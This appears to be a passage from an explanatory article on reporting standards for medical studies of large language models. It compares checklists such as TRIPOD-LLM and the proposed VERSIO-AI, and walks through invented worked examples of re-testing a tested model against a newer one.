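Medical researchers already have several reporting guidelines. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers studies that develop, adapt or evaluate LLMs in health care. MI-CLEAR-LLM, the checklist Ko and colleagues used, is narrower and focuses on tests of accuracy. Park and colleagues updated it in 2025 to cover models accessed through APIs and models that researchers run themselves.

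CONSORT-AI is a 2020 guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI interventions. Teams that follow it state which version of the algorithm they used, but it predates ChatGPT and reasoning modes.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for the many studies that only test an existing model on a task. They hope other guidelines will absorb its items.

| Detail | TRIPOD-LLM | MI-CLEAR-LLM (2025) | VERSIO-AI (proposed) |
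|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Yes | Yes, ideally down to the minor version | Core item |
| Evaluation date | For closed models | For closed models | Covered, but not a core item |
| Access route | Yes, such as the API or code used | Yes, with the reason for choosing it | Covered |
| Reasoning mode | Not named | Not named | Core item |
| Tools | Not named | Web search and retrieval | Covered |

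The TRIPOD-LLM checklist includes the model version, the date for closed models, the prompting process and settings such as temperature. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore overstate its gaps when they place the model snapshot, evaluation date, prompting strategy and sampling settings outside its scope. Its clearer omissions are reasoning mode and tools. Neither TRIPOD-LLM nor MI-CLEAR-LLM has an item on why the team chose its model or which newer models had come out by publication.

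Other fields are developing similar rules. The *GUIDE-LLM checklist*, for behavioural science, includes the version, access date and access route among its minimum requirements.

#### The three core items of VERSIO-AI

VERSIO-AI's core items are:

- the exact model version
- the capability the paper makes a claim about, which should fit the tier of model tested
- whether reasoning was on, if the model had such a mode

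Under the second item, a team that tested only a small, cheap model should not present its result as the limit of what AI can do. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that all three items would take about two sentences, and suggest that journals reject papers without them before peer review.

The evaluation date would be a useful fourth core item. A snapshot's name may show how old the model is, but not what else was available when the team ran its test.

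Version 1.2 of the checklist was open for comment for 60 days from the September 2026 version of the audit, so the period should have ended by late November. Gringras and Salahshoor expected comments to change the second core item and the item on sampling. It is unclear whether they have since revised the checklist or whether any journal has adopted it, so for now it is best treated as a proposal.

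### Rewriting a vague sentence

The abstract of the invented study might say:

> Large language models are not reliable enough to triage emergency patients.

A more specific version would be:

> In March 2025, we tested gpt-4o-2024-05-13 through OpenAI's API without tools. It chose the correct urgency for 408 of 600 written emergency cases (68%), below our preset minimum of 90%.

The new sentence names the model and the date. It also replaces "not reliable enough" with a standard that readers can check, and "emergency patients" with the written cases the team used. Readers who think the 90% standard is too strict or too lenient can judge the 68% result for themselves.

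The rewrite narrows the conclusion, and some authors may fear that this makes the paper seem less important. They can still argue for a broader conclusion in the discussion section, where they have room to explain why other models might fail in the same way.

### Iacono's six practices

Iacono goes beyond describing the original test and proposes six practices for keeping its conclusions up to date. In the invented study, they would work as follows:

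1. The team states what kind of claim it is making. The 68% is a claim about capability, which may date quickly.
2. It publishes "Model Facts", a full record of the model and its configuration. Besides the details above, this includes the system prompt, sampling settings, number of repetitions and cost.
3. When the journal accepts the paper, the team adds a note on newer models and says which conclusions they might affect. The note could say that GPT-5 scores 21 points higher than the tested model on the ECI and may do better on these cases, but that the team has not tested it.
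4. Before the study begins, the team plans a small re-test for any important claim that a newer model could overturn.
5. It leaves the original analysis unchanged and publishes the re-test as a dated supplement, whatever the result.
6. It writes its findings in dated language and decides what will prompt the next review. This could be a major new model, the retirement of the old one, a change of tools or a fixed date.

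The third practice takes almost no extra work because it does not require a new experiment. Iacono followed it in his paper, which he produced with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in ChatGPT. His data cutoff was 17 July 2026, and ten days later he noted two new Google models and explained why they did not affect his figures. He could not give the exact build of GPT-5.6 because ChatGPT did not show it.

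Re-tests are rare. Of Iacono's 40 papers, 35 tested at least one model family that had a newer version by the time the paper appeared, but only three papers clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor. A fourth added a newer model without presenting it as an update.

Iacono has not tested the practices as a system. Nobody yet knows how well a small re-test predicts the result of a full one, or whether different reviewers would agree on which claims need re-testing.

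### A re-test of 60 cases

Suppose the team draws 60 of its 600 cases at random before the study starts and reserves them for a re-test. GPT-4o gets 41 of them right. After acceptance, the team runs the same 60 cases on GPT-5, with the same prompt and no tools. These results are also invented:

| | GPT-5 right | GPT-5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o right | 39 | 2 |
| GPT-4o wrong | 12 | 7 |

GPT-5 corrects 12 of the old model's errors and makes 2 new ones, so accuracy rises from 41 of 60 (68%) to 51 of 60 (85%). If the models were equally good, each of the 14 cases on which they disagree would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The exact paired test, known as McNemar's test, asks how often 14 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2:

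p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 212 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The numbers in brackets are the number of ways to get zero, one and two heads in 14 tosses, and the 2 in front doubles their total to include equally uneven splits in the other direction. A difference this large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from about 5 to 28 percentage points, so the re-test shows a clear gain, but its exact size is uncertain.

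The re-test also changes the study's conclusion about the 90% standard. GPT-4o was clearly below it. GPT-5 scored 85%, with an interval of about 74% to 92%, so the team can no longer rule out that a current model meets the standard. The team would need to test more cases to find out.

A small re-test can easily miss a modest improvement. If GPT-5 had corrected five errors and made two new ones, accuracy would have risen by 5 points, with p ≈ 0.45. The team should not then call its conclusion "stable", because the interval for the change would run from about 4 points worse to 14 points better.

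The calculation requires a saved answer for every case. If the team had recorded only the total of 41, the team could not tell how many errors the newer model corrected and how many new ones it made. The team should also keep the reserved cases private until the re-test, because a later model might otherwise be trained on them.

Even with the same prompt, the comparison does not isolate a single cause. GPT-5 can reason before it answers and GPT-4o cannot, so the gain may come partly from the reasoning mode. If the team also added web search for GPT-5, it would be comparing two systems rather than just the models.

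#### Why the choice of cases matters

Iacono recommends choosing the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as difficult ones, important types of failure and cases near a decision threshold. This is an efficient way to find out whether a known weakness remains, but it no longer estimates how much accuracy has changed across all 600 cases.

Suppose doctors had rated 150 of the 600 cases as hard before the study:

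| Cases | Share of all cases | GPT-4o | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Other | 75% | 77.3% | 90% | 12.7 points |
| All | 100% | 68% | 85% | 17 points |

A re-test of hard cases alone would find a gain of 30 points, almost twice the overall figure. The team could avoid this problem by sampling both groups and weighting the results by their shares:

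0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 12.7 ≈ 17 points

Re-testing only the cases that the old model got wrong would be worse. On the 19 reserved cases that GPT-4o failed, accuracy would rise from 0% to 63%, and the team would miss the two new errors. Even GPT-4o might get some of the 19 right on a second attempt, because a model's answers can vary from run to run. The team could mistake this variation for progress.

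### Trials and reviews that expect the model to change

A re-test works well when the questions are fixed and there are no human participants. For a long trial, researchers can instead treat the model as a replaceable part of the tool they are testing. The protocol then sets out when to change the model and what checks a new one must pass.

The biology trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues partly followed this approach by giving participants new models as they came out. The result therefore reflects access to a changing set of leading models in the summer of 2025, not the effect of any one of them. METR's first trial with software developers also let participants choose their AI tools.

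A trial that changes models partway through needs a control group without AI in every period. Suppose 50% of patients recover without an AI tool throughout a trial. With the tool, 60% recover while it runs the first model and 70% after the team replaces that model. If both periods have the same number of patients, the average benefit is 15 percentage points, which neither model produced. The team should report the benefit in each period, 10 and 20 points, as well as the average. Each period's estimate would be less precise, with a confidence interval about 1.4 times as wide as the one for the whole trial.

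Such comparisons require the team to record which model each participant used. If participants can choose among several models, as in the biology trial, those who pick the newest may also differ in skill or interest, so comparing them with the other participants would not isolate the effect of the model.

Reviews of earlier studies can also be updated as new evidence arrives. Shan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that LLMs were still less accurate than clinical professionals, but 20 of the 30 studies they reviewed had tested GPT-4, 14 had tested GPT-3.5 and only 2 had tested GPT-4o. A continuously updated, or "living", review would add studies of newer models as they appeared and report results separately for each generation.

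Some AI measurements are already updated after publication. Epoch AI refits its capability index as new benchmark results arrive, and METR adds models to its page of time horizons. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a web tool, FrontierLag, that uses quarterly updates to Epoch AI's data to show how far a published paper's model was from the frontier. They plan to repeat their whole audit in the second quarter of 2028.

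FrontierLag updates the information about a paper's lag, not the paper's findings. A living review has a similar limit because it can add results only after someone has run the studies. If most new papers still test old models, frequent updates will not make the review current.

### Cost, registered protocols and missing evidence

The simplest objection to re-testing is its cost. Iacono agrees that repeating every study after every release would be expensive and often unnecessary, and would re-test only claims that matter and are likely to change. In the invented study, running 60 cases cost about a tenth as much as running all 600 on the same model. But if doctors had to mark long written answers, their time could cost more than running the model. Repeating a human trial would also require new participants.

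Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay for access to models. They warn that independent groups might otherwise keep testing older models through free accounts, while well-funded laboratories with industry ties do most of the frontier testing. They did not estimate how much funding would reduce the lag.

Researchers may also worry that adding a new model would break their registered protocol, which is meant to prevent changes after they have seen the results. A separate re-test need not break the protocol if the original analysis stays intact. Researchers should register in advance how they will choose the cases and the newer model, for example by taking the public model with the highest ECI on the day of acceptance. Otherwise they could try several models and report only the one that supported their argument.

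When a provider hides the model snapshot or routing decision, researchers can still give the test date, save the answers and say what they could not find out. Testing through an API or using an open-weight model would give them more control, but neither can replace a test of the chatbot people use.

The most serious objection is that no one has shown that disclosure shortens evaluation lag. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, papers that gave a test date had a median gap of 3.52 points, versus 10.45 for the full sample. This difference doesn't show that reporting the date led researchers to choose better models, because teams that report dates may be more careful in other ways, and most of the gaps in the full sample are based on assumed test dates.

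The planned 2028 audit could show whether reporting has improved and whether the gap has narrowed, but not whether one caused the other. A stronger test would compare journals that adopt a checklist at different times, or would require the checklist for a random half of submissions. Even then, an effect on model choice might take years to appear, because many authors would see the checklist only after finishing their experiments. Funders and ethics committees could ask about the model earlier, while the team can still change it.
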